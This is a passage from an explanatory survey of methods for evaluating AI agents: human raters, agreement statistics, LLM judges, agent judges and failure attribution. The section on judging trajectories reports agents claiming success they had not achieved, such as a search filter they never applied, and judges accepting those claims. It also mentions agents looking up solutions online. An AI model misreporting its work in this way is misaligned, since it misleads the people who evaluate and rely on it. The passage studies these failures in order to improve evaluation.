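Evaluators usually ask people to judge work that fixed code can't grade, such as a logo or a research summary. Raters can notice faults and recognize good solutions that nobody foresaw. They also make mistakes, and two careful raters often disagree about the same work.

### What raters do

In the simplest format, a rater passes or fails a whole run. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this format for 240 freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and browser games. Three raters compared each agent's work with a professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority verdict counted. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Such a verdict shows whether someone could use the work, but like any single final score, it does not show where the agent went wrong or how close it came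 to passing.

A rater can instead check a list of requirements one by one. An agent that meets six of eight gets credit for those six, and its developers can see which two it missed. But the list may leave out something the work needs to be acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed lists, then gave them up because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

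Raters can also compare two outputs and choose the better one. This picks up small differences, even between two failures, so it suits a direct comparison of a team of agents with a single agent. But a preference alone doesn't show whether either output is good enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a professional's work as one of the outputs. Experts in the relevant occupation rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's outputs as good as or better than the professional's.

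Raters in such comparisons should not know which system produced which output. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the writing style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. In a comparison of a team with a single agent, showing raters the agents' messages would reveal which is which just as easily.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% for their pass/fail ratings. But when nearly every project fails, raters will usually agree even if they judge badly. If two people each passed a random 3% of projects, they would still agree on about 94%.

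Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that the raters would reach by chance if each kept the same pass rate but chose which runs to pass at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 runs. Each passes 10, but only five of these are the same runs.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 5 | 5 |
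| Rater A fails | 5 | 85 |

If two raters each pass 10 of 100 runs and agree on 90, their raw agreement is 0.90. By chance, both would pass 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of runs and both would fail 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the expected chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.82. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, less than half of the possible improvement over chance. If each had passed 50 runs and they had still agreed on 90, pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

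How much a low kappa matters depends on what the ratings are for. Both raters put the success rate at 10%, but each rejects half of the runs that the other passes, so their labels are a poor reference for checking whether another grader passes the right runs.

Two studies with similar raw agreement can have different kappas. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks with tools, two raters agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs, with a kappa of 0.66. In *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, raters agreed 72% of the time, but kappa was only 0.43. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 37% in *RideWay* and 51% in *IHBench*. *IHBench* also used about 30 raters per study, each judging about 20 items, so its kappa includes differences between many individuals.

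Rates of agreement on preferences are hard to compare across studies because researchers define agreement differently. Mazeika and colleagues count only identical answers to a three-way question (one output, the other or a tie) and report 56.9%. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71%, but they give half credit when one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner. Raters who chose among the three answers at random would score 33% on Mazeika's measure and 56% on Patwardhan's. Both results are about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so the two groups of raters may have agreed about equally well.

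### The DevAI panel

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, measured how often experts disagree when they check requirements. Their dataset, DevAI, has 55 AI-development tasks, such as building a system that recognizes emotions in speech. Together, the tasks contain 365 requirements, which a rater marks as satisfied or not, and 125 optional preferences.

The requirements form a directed acyclic graph: each one lists the requirements it depends on, and the dependencies never form a loop. In one task, the agent has to write a script (R0), generate images at 1080p resolution (R1) and hide the word "FUTURE" in the images (R2). R2 depends on R1, which depends on R0. If the script doesn't meet R0, scoring that accounts for the dependencies gives no credit for the images either.

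Zhuge and colleagues ran three coding systems on the tasks, all using GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements when each was counted separately, but 29.0% when a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met. On the same two measures, OpenHands scored 42.9% and 28.7%, and MetaGPT scored 22.1% and 6.6%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one whole task, and MetaGPT completed none.

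Three of the paper's authors, all AI experts, gave these scores. They discussed basic standards, then rated everything separately with minimal instructions, because Zhuge and colleagues wanted to capture the biases of ordinary human evaluation. The rating took about 58 hours, or roughly a minute for each rater to judge one system on one requirement. Pairs of raters disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of judgments.

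The three experts disagreed partly because they used different rules. Expert 38bb wanted code to run and do its job, and judged it by eye only when an earlier failure stopped it from running. Expert cn9o ran nothing and judged all the code by eye, and expert 231a also saw no need to run it. Raters could also miss evidence, such as an error message deep in a long log.

The experts then spent another 28.5 hours discussing their differences until they reached a consensus. The table compares this consensus with their original ratings. The last row, calculated from the consensus scores, shows how closely a grader that marked every requirement as failed would agree with the consensus.

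| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38bb | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| 231a | 92.1% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| cn9o | 83.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Majority vote | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Fails everything | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

Zhuge and colleagues warn that agreement rates can mislead when agents rarely meet requirements. The rater cn9o's raw agreement was highest on MetaGPT, at 83.3%, but marking every requirement as unmet would have scored only about five points lower. On GPT-Pilot, cn9o's agreement was 76.2%, and marking every requirement as unmet would have scored 21 points lower.

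The majority vote was closer to the consensus than any individual was, which Zhuge and colleagues take as a sign that both are near the truth. But the comparison isn't independent, since the same three people produced all the ratings. They treated unanimous first-round verdicts as trustworthy, so a mistake that all three made would probably have survived. The discussion did overturn some majority verdicts, including those on about 22 of the 365 requirements for GPT-Pilot, and may have corrected errors in doing so.

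### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

The DevAI experts judged work that they had commissioned. The people best placed to judge a repair to an open-source project are its maintainers, who decide whether to merge a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or send it back.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a small trial in which no project maintainers took part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and the researchers estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each.

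METR then recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest for *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). They reviewed 296 agent patches covering 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

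The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so the researchers divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34% to 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before it. The researchers conclude that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

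The adjustment is rough because it assumes that the maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never approve a bad one. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A simple 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so a merge rate of 34% could be adjusted to anything from 42% to 62%. The published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so there is no kappa for their decisions. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest has stricter standards or had a stricter reviewer.

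Only some rejections mean that the tests were wrong. Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, which good tests should catch. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench isn't designed to measure. This difference can affect comparisons between systems. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality in the reviews.

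The agents also had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after review. The maintainers worked on old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts or a round of feedback might close much of the gap. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstate how much of an agent's work is ready to merge, but weak evidence about what agents could achieve in normal use.

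Pull requests in everyday projects also involve work that SWE-bench leaves out. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that documentation, style and negotiation with reviewers accounted for 52.4% of the revisions to agents' pull requests. Real merge decisions are also imperfect labels of patch quality, since a maintainer might close a good patch because someone else has already fixed the bug. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that merge outcomes are unreliable without the review discussions, and inspected 717 pull requests by hand.

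Maintainers can also write their standards down in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided the criteria into blockers, any of which reduces a patch's score to zero, and lesser points such as readability. Programs and language models apply the criteria. To test the criteria, each maintainer tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution and wrote a valid alternative to the expected one. In a later revision, a run also scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

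These criteria still reflect individual judgment. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to use a new function for all warning messages. It called the function for the first line of a longer message and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the patch failed a blocker because a future change to the function would affect only the first line. Another maintainer might have considered this minor.

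### Why human labels serve as the reference

Success in open-ended work depends on whether the result meets people's needs, for example whether a client would accept a floor plan. Researchers therefore check other graders against human labels, as Zhuge and colleagues did when they compared automated judges with their human raters' consensus on DevAI. Human raters can also explain a verdict so that others can challenge it.

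Errors in the labels limit what such a check can show. A grader that matched the DevAI consensus perfectly would have agreed with cn9o on only 76% of GPT-Pilot's requirements, so it would have looked mediocre if cn9o's ratings had been the reference. A grader can also look better than it is when it shares the raters' mistakes, for instance if both overrate long, polished reports.

Consensus mainly removes individual raters' mistakes, and the discussion it requires took a third of the DevAI panel's 86.5 hours. *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses a less time-consuming procedure for coding agents, in which a third person reads two raters' scores and reasons, examines the work and sets the final grade. Because this person has seen the earlier scores, a rater's agreement with the final grade can look better than agreement between two independent raters. *Trace2Eval* reports the two kinds of agreement separately.

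More discussion won't help if nobody on the panel knows what to look for. A maintainer can spot a broken convention that three other programmers would miss, but such expertise is scarce. Zhuge and colleagues estimated that their exercise cost about $1,300, assuming only $15 an hour. In *GDPval*, each comparison took an expert more than an hour, and the main results use 1,980 comparisons per model. FrontierCode's maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours in total, although their criteria can be used to grade new agents without another round of reviews.

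Few projects can afford to have several experts judge every run. A reasonable compromise is to have two qualified people rate random samples of runs separately, then settle their disagreements. Publishing the original ratings as well as the final labels lets readers calculate kappa and see what share of the labels the raters disputed.

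## Language models as judges of agent runs

Many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that reads an agent's answer or trajectory and returns a verdict without gathering further evidence. They do this because expert reviews are expensive and fixed checking code has to be written separately for each kind of task.

The method became popular in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Their GPT-4 judge agreed with people about which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time. Lù and colleagues recount that in 2024 Pan and colleagues tried four judges on a GPT-4 agent's WebArena runs, and the best one matched WebArena's own grader in 80.6% of cases. This figure measures something different from the first, because WebArena's grader is a program. It misses many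 successful runs, so a judge that caught those successes would have scored lower.

### What the judge reads and returns

The designer of a judge decides what it reads, what questions it answers, and what form its verdict takes. Lù and colleagues give their judge the user's goal, every action with the agent's stated reasoning, and the final web page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. They ask it whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, how efficient it was on a four-level scale, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. The judge writes out its reasoning, then puts each answer between fixed tags so that a program can extract it.

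Other designs condense the run before judging it. In NNetNav, one model describes what changed from each page to the next, and a second model reads these descriptions and rates the run from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as success.

The wording of the rubric affects how strict a judge is. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tell their judge that an agent may finish a task midway through a run, and that later actions matter only if they undo the result. They also tell it to be balanced, because very strict conditions tend to make a judge reject successful runs. The judge returns a 1 or a 0, a confidence level and a short reason.

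### Measuring position, verbosity and self-preference bias

Research on chat judges has identified three common biases. Each needs its own test, because a judge can agree with people fairly often and still be consistently biased.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Evaluators measure it by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose that in 100 pairs the judge picks the same answer both times in 80, the first-listed answer both times in 15, and the second-listed answer both times in 5. It is then consistent on 80% of pairs and favours the first position. As a precaution, evaluators often count the 20 inconsistent pairs as ties.

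Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. To test for it, evaluators can pad an answer with repetition and see how often the verdict improves. Counting how often the longer answer wins isn't enough, since longer answers may also be more complete.

A judge with self-preference bias favours text from its own underlying model. Researchers test for this by comparing how often the judge prefers that model's answers with how often people prefer them. The human ratings are necessary because the model's answers may be better.

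A pass/fail judge reads one run at a time, so the order of two answers can't affect it, but a bias towards longer answers or towards its own model's output still can. A team of agents may produce a longer final report than a single agent, for example. The data from Lù and colleagues allow a rough check for self-preference, because GPT-4o served as both an agent and a judge. The success rate it assigned as a judge exceeded the experts' by 4.0 points for the GPT-4o agent, 5.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.5 for Llama 3.3 and 9.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. These figures could hide a small self-preference, but the largest gap was for Qwen2.5-VL, another company's model.

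### Why a trajectory is harder to judge than an answer

A model judging a chat response can read the whole answer, but an agent's real output is a change to a website, phone or database, and the trajectory is only a partial record of that change. The trajectory also includes the agent's claims about what it did, which may be false.

Lù and colleagues found that judges often accepted such claims. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but stated that it had succeeded, and the judge passed that run too.

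Judges also overlooked parts of the instruction. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent had the requested travel time on its screen but reported the task as impossible. The judge noted that the time was visible and passed the run.

Withholding the agent's reasoning from the judge would remove some misleading claims and may lower the judge's accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues found that, when judges were given three screenshots per run, including the reasoning raised a GPT-5-mini judge's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and made no difference for a Qwen2.5-VL judge. Withholding the reasoning may be even more useful when judging teams, whose transcripts can contain claims from several agents that the work is done.

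Giving the judge more material does not reliably help. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree and 62.1% with both. With the same image budget, Wang and colleagues' GPT-5-mini judge was right on 91.2% of runs when given up to 16 fairly sharp screenshots, but on only 86.6% when given up to 192 very small ones.

### AgentRewardBench

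Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to measure how reliable such judges are on web tasks. They took 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (tasks that require looking at images), AssistantBench (questions about live websites), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (office work in the business software ServiceNow). Agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL produced the 1,302 trajectories mentioned earlier.

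Six specialists in web agents labelled the runs for success, side effects and repetition. A second annotator relabelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the original success label in 89.3% of cases. Agreement may differ for other agents and benchmarks.

The researchers tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs and kept the rest for development. The table shows five of these judges, along with the benchmarks' own rule-based graders. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high.

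| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with accessibility tree | 68.8% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o with a caption of the final page | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |

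The GPT-4o judge has the best F1, but about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. The rule-based graders made fewer such mistakes but missed far more successes. For example, in one WebArena task, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence was marked as failing because the rule accepted only the park's name.

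A judge's overall precision can hide large differences between benchmarks. The GPT-4o judge's precision was 94.6% on WorkArena but only 63.0% on the harder WorkArena++, although both use the same software. Its reliability also varied between the questions in its prompt. It flagged 96.9% of the runs in which the agent repeated itself, and 80.4% of its repetition warnings were correct. It also flagged 91.7% of the runs with side effects, but only 7.7% of its side-effect warnings were correct. Evaluators therefore need to validate each question separately.

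### From judge errors to reported scores

Precision and recall determine how far a judge's reported success rate is from the true one. Let s be the share of runs that truly succeed. The judge correctly passes sR of all runs, and these make up a fraction P of everything it passes. Therefore

reported success = true success × recall / precision = sR / P

For an agent with a true success rate of 30%, the rule-based graders' figures imply a measured rate of about 20% (0.30 × 0.559 / 0.838), and the GPT-4o judge's figures imply about 36% (0.30 × 0.831 / 0.698). Two papers could thus report scores 16 points apart for the same runs if one used the rules and the other used the judge.

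This formula doesn't carry over to much stronger or weaker agents, because their success rates change the judge's precision. The earlier formula for programmatic graders is a better basis for such predictions. With recall and the false-positive rate f (the share of failed runs that the judge passes), it becomes:

reported success = sR + (1 − s)f

Experts counted about 27% of the test runs as successful, which implies that the GPT-4o judge passed about 13% of the failures. If its error rates stayed the same for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the judge would pass 0.60 × 0.831 + 0.40 × 0.13, or about 55%, of the agent's runs. The formula based on precision wrongly predicts 71%. With these error rates, the judge would overstate true success rates below about 44% and understate those above it, so the same judge that inflated the scores of 2025's web agents could deflate those of better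 agents.

### When judge errors reverse a ranking

The same errors can put the wrong system first. On WebArena, experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put Qwen ahead, with 52.6% against 50.0%. WebArena's own rules also put Qwen ahead, with 29.5% against 25.6%, so comparing the two automatic graders would not have revealed the error. Each agent attempted fewer than 100 of these tasks, so the reported leads could be due to chance.

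A comparison between a single agent and a team can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the single agent truly succeeds on 40% of tasks and the team on 35%. The judge passes 85% of the successful runs from both, but it passes 10% of the single agent's failures and 25% of the team's. The reported scores are then:

- single agent: 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 40%;
- team: 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.65 × 0.25 = 46%.

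The team appears to lead by six points when it is five points behind. This could happen if the team has a reviewer whose approval appears in the transcript and sways the judge. AgentRewardBench doesn't include teams, so its results can't show how common the problem is.

Checking the judge only on the single agent would not reveal the error. The judge wrongly fails 6% of that agent's runs and wrongly passes another 6%, so its score of 40% is exactly right by coincidence.

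If evaluators know R and f for each system, they can recover the true rate from the reported rate q:

true success = (q − f) / (R − f)

For the team, this gives (0.46 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25), or 35%. In practice, evaluators have to estimate both error rates from human-labelled runs. If the judge passes 25 of 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval for f runs from about 17% to 34%, and the team's corrected score could be from 24% to 43%. One hundred labelled failures are therefore enough to show that the judge is too lenient with the team, but too few to show which system is better.

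### MobileJudgeBench

Newer models make better judges, at least for tasks on phones. Wang and colleagues' MobileJudgeBench, from August 2026, contains 931 runs by four agents in 68 Android apps, on tasks from six existing benchmarks. Two to four graduate students independently labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed on whether it succeeded in 88.4% of cases. After they settled their disagreements, 52.8% of the runs counted as successful.

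The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges. AndroidArena's method relies mainly on text describing the actions and screens. One of A3's methods uses only the final screen, and the other splits the task into sub-goals and checks each. SPA-Bench's method uses every screenshot, with the agent's taps marked, and another method adapts the prompt from AgentRewardBench. The simple judge gets the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots, enough to include every screenshot for nearly 99% of runs. The table shows each judge's accuracy, the share of runs on which it agreed with the human label.

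| Underlying model | Simple judge | AgentRewardBench | SPA-Bench | AndroidArena | A3, final screen | A3, sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 89.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% | 83.8% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 87.2% | 84.7% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
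| GLM-4.6V | 84.9% | 86.1% | 82.2% | 83.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% |

Elaborate judging procedures brought little benefit here. The simple judge reached the highest accuracy, 90.9%, with Gemini 3 Flash. It was also the best method with GPT-5-mini and Qwen, and came within 1.2 points of the best with the other two models.

Changing a judge's model can affect its accuracy as much as changing its method. SPA-Bench's method was right on 80.1% of runs with Qwen and 90.6% with GPT-5-mini. Across all 30 judges, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model 21%. Without the two weak A3 methods, method explained 11% and model 49%. Wang and colleagues treat this second calculation as a sensitivity check because they excluded those methods after seeing the results.

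The judge models also made different kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of the five judging methods taken from other benchmarks got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, the judges had rejected a success in 30 of 48 such runs, often because they relied on the final screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen, they had passed a failure in 71 of 78. Many of those runs were incomplete or broke a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park. Switching judge models during a comparison could therefore favour one system, even if both models are equally accurate overall.

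Much of the gap between the best phone judge's 90.9% accuracy and the 69.8% precision of the GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench comes from the choice of metric and the mix of runs. The GPT-4o judge's accuracy on the web tasks is about 86%. If it kept the same error rates on a set of runs in which 52.8% succeed, its precision would rise to about 88%, the same as the phone judge's. The phone judge passed about 15% of failed runs, slightly more than the GPT-4o judge did, and was more accurate mainly because it recognized 96.3% of successes. The tasks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it gives no sign that false passes have become rarer.

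### Which quality metrics predict correct rankings

Anyone choosing a judge to compare agents needs to know which of these metrics to look at. Wang and colleagues treated each pairing of an agent model with a benchmark as a separate agent, which gave them 24 agents to rank. They compared each judge's ranking with the human ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They then checked which quality metrics were highest for the judges whose rankings were closest to the human one.

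| Quality metric | Correlation with correct ranking |
|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.00 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successful runs that a judge passes and the share of failed runs that it rejects. It was the best predictor of how closely a judge's success rates matched those from human judgments.

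Precision did not predict how well a judge ranked agents, because a judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes. AndroidArena's method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 91.1% but missed a third of the successes and had the lowest ranking correlation, 0.69. SPA-Bench's method with Qwen had the lowest precision, 73.3%, but a ranking correlation of 0.92. It ranked the agents well even though its estimates of their success rates were off by 17 points on average.

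Lù and colleagues made precision their main metric for a different purpose, selecting successful runs as training data. Wang and colleagues found weak support for that choice when they trained phone agents with rewards from judges. Of two judges with the same accuracy, the one with higher precision produced an agent whose best score on easy tasks was 2.7 points higher. On the full set of tasks, the two agents were level at the end of training.

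The highest correlations, around 0.97, may overstate how well judges can rank similar systems. The 24 agents' true success rates ranged from 14% to 89%, and a judge can make many mistakes and still correctly rank agents that far apart. It is much harder to rank a team and a single agent whose success rates differ by five percentage points.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a team fails, its developers also want to know which agent was responsible and where the run went wrong. Judges can attempt this task, called failure attribution, by reading the transcript. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When.

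In a failed run, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error if replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the run succeed. When several pairs qualify, the earliest counts as the answer.

Suppose a planner asks for sales figures from the wrong year, a researcher finds them and a writer reports them. The failure becomes visible in the writer's answer, but the planner's request is the decisive error because correcting it would have made the run succeed. The annotators did not rerun the corrected transcripts, so they had to judge what would have happened.

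Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Of these, 126 come from agent teams that a program assembled for each question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, whose transcripts are much longer. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

The researchers prompted GPT-4o to read the whole transcript at once, to read it step by step until it found a mistake, or to repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. Both figures are averages over the two types of team, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question. Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o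 was useful for naming the agent but hardly better than chance at finding the step.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on the same problem. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) keeps GPT-4o but gives it a more structured procedure, EMFA. The procedure traces information backwards from the failed answer, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and selects up to four suspect steps. The model then assesses whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The table compares the results, using the 2025 scores that GPT-4o achieved without access to the correct answer.

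| Judge | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole transcript (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
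| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Judges have improved most at finding the step. The best now identify it in about half of the shorter transcripts and a third of the longer ones, although they still name the wrong agent in many runs. The figures for the newest models are imprecise. Zheng, Wu and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 shorter and 28 longer transcripts, and a score of 35.7% on 28 transcripts has a 95% interval from about 21% to 54%.

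EMFA's gains may depend partly on the model and the dataset. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.7, step-level accuracy fell to about 40% for the assembled teams and 25% to 29% for Magentic-One. EMFA's rules for deciding which agent is responsible may also suit the Who&When labels better than other ways of assigning blame.

### How far to trust the attribution labels

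A judge may disagree with the label because the label is debatable. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents TraceElephant, a later dataset of 220 failures with complete execution records. Before any discussion, its three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did. MP-Bench, the dataset in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, allows for such disagreement, and its annotators can mark any number of steps as having led to the failure.

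*AgentRx* (2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent could not recover. Its 170 failed runs include 39 by a single agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and 44 transcripts from Who&When. Who&When has a different target, the earliest decisive error, which a team may still have several chances to correct. So accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

A judge can also score well by exploiting regularities in the data. Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error at a known step, which produced many labelled failures with little effort. In single-agent runs, the insertion also removed all the reasoning after that step. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), picking the last step that contains reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time in these runs.

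In ordinary transcripts, a step's position can reveal whether it is the labelled one, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports how much a method gains over a guess based on position alone. Zheng, Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models. For one model with seven billion parameters, the classifier found the labelled step in 47.6% of the shorter transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model's activations contain information about the error that is missing from its answers. But some of the classifier's advantage could come from learning where the labelled steps usually fall.

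For debugging, an approximate location is often enough. In the 2025 tests on Magentic-One, GPT-4o, when given the whole transcript, came within five steps of the labelled error in 43.1% of runs. All three prompting methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures overall. Developers can use these failure counts to decide which agent to work on first, then read the individual transcripts themselves before changing it.

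## Agents as judges

An agent judge is a language model with tools that runs its own checks on the finished work and bases its verdict on the results. If an agent reports saving a spreadsheet, for example, the judge can open the file and check the figures, whereas a judge that only reads the transcript cannot tell whether they are right. This access helps only if the judge looks in the right place and correctly interprets what it finds.

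### One requirement through the 2024 system

Zhuge and colleagues introduced the name Agent-as-a-Judge for an eight-module system that grades work on the DevAI AI-development tasks, which their three experts had also graded. One requirement it checks, from the hidden-text task described earlier, is that the generated images have 1080p resolution and are in a folder called "results".

The graph module maps the project's files and the dependencies between them. The locate module compares the requirement with the project's structure and returns up to five paths, which here might be the script that makes the images and the images themselves. The read module opens these files and can handle images as well as code. The search module looks for related snippets elsewhere in the code. The retrieve module searches the developer agent's trajectory for the latest steps that ran, loaded or saved the files,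 along with any error messages.

The ask module then gives the evidence to a language model, which returns "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short reason. The memory module supplies earlier verdicts, such as whether the script met its own requirement, and the planning module selects the next step. None of the eight modules runs the submitted code, so the system judges it by reading the files and logs.

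To see which modules helped, Zhuge and colleagues added them one at a time and compared the verdicts on OpenHands' work with the experts' consensus. With the ask module alone, 65.0% of verdicts matched. Adding graph raised the match rate to 76.0%, then read raised it to 82.2% and locate to 90.4%. Adding search lowered it to 86.1%, probably because the projects were small enough for the model to read in full and the snippets only added noise.

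Adding the retrieve module made almost no difference for OpenHands but raised agreement on GPT-Pilot's work from 83.9% to 86.6%. The planning and memory modules did not help, because unstable plans produced inconsistent evidence and an error in one remembered verdict could carry over to the next. The best version kept only the graph, locate, read, retrieve and ask modules, so it is closer to a fixed procedure for finding the right files than to an agent that plans its own investigation.

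### Agreement with the human consensus

Zhuge and colleagues use the alignment rate, which is the share of individual requirements on which the judge's verdict matches the consensus. They also use judge shift, which is the absolute difference between the share of requirements the judge marks as satisfied and the share satisfied according to the consensus. The table gives the alignment rate, followed by the judge shift in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

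| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without trajectory | 84.2%, shift 2.7 | 65.3%, shift 32.2 | 60.4%, shift 31.4 |
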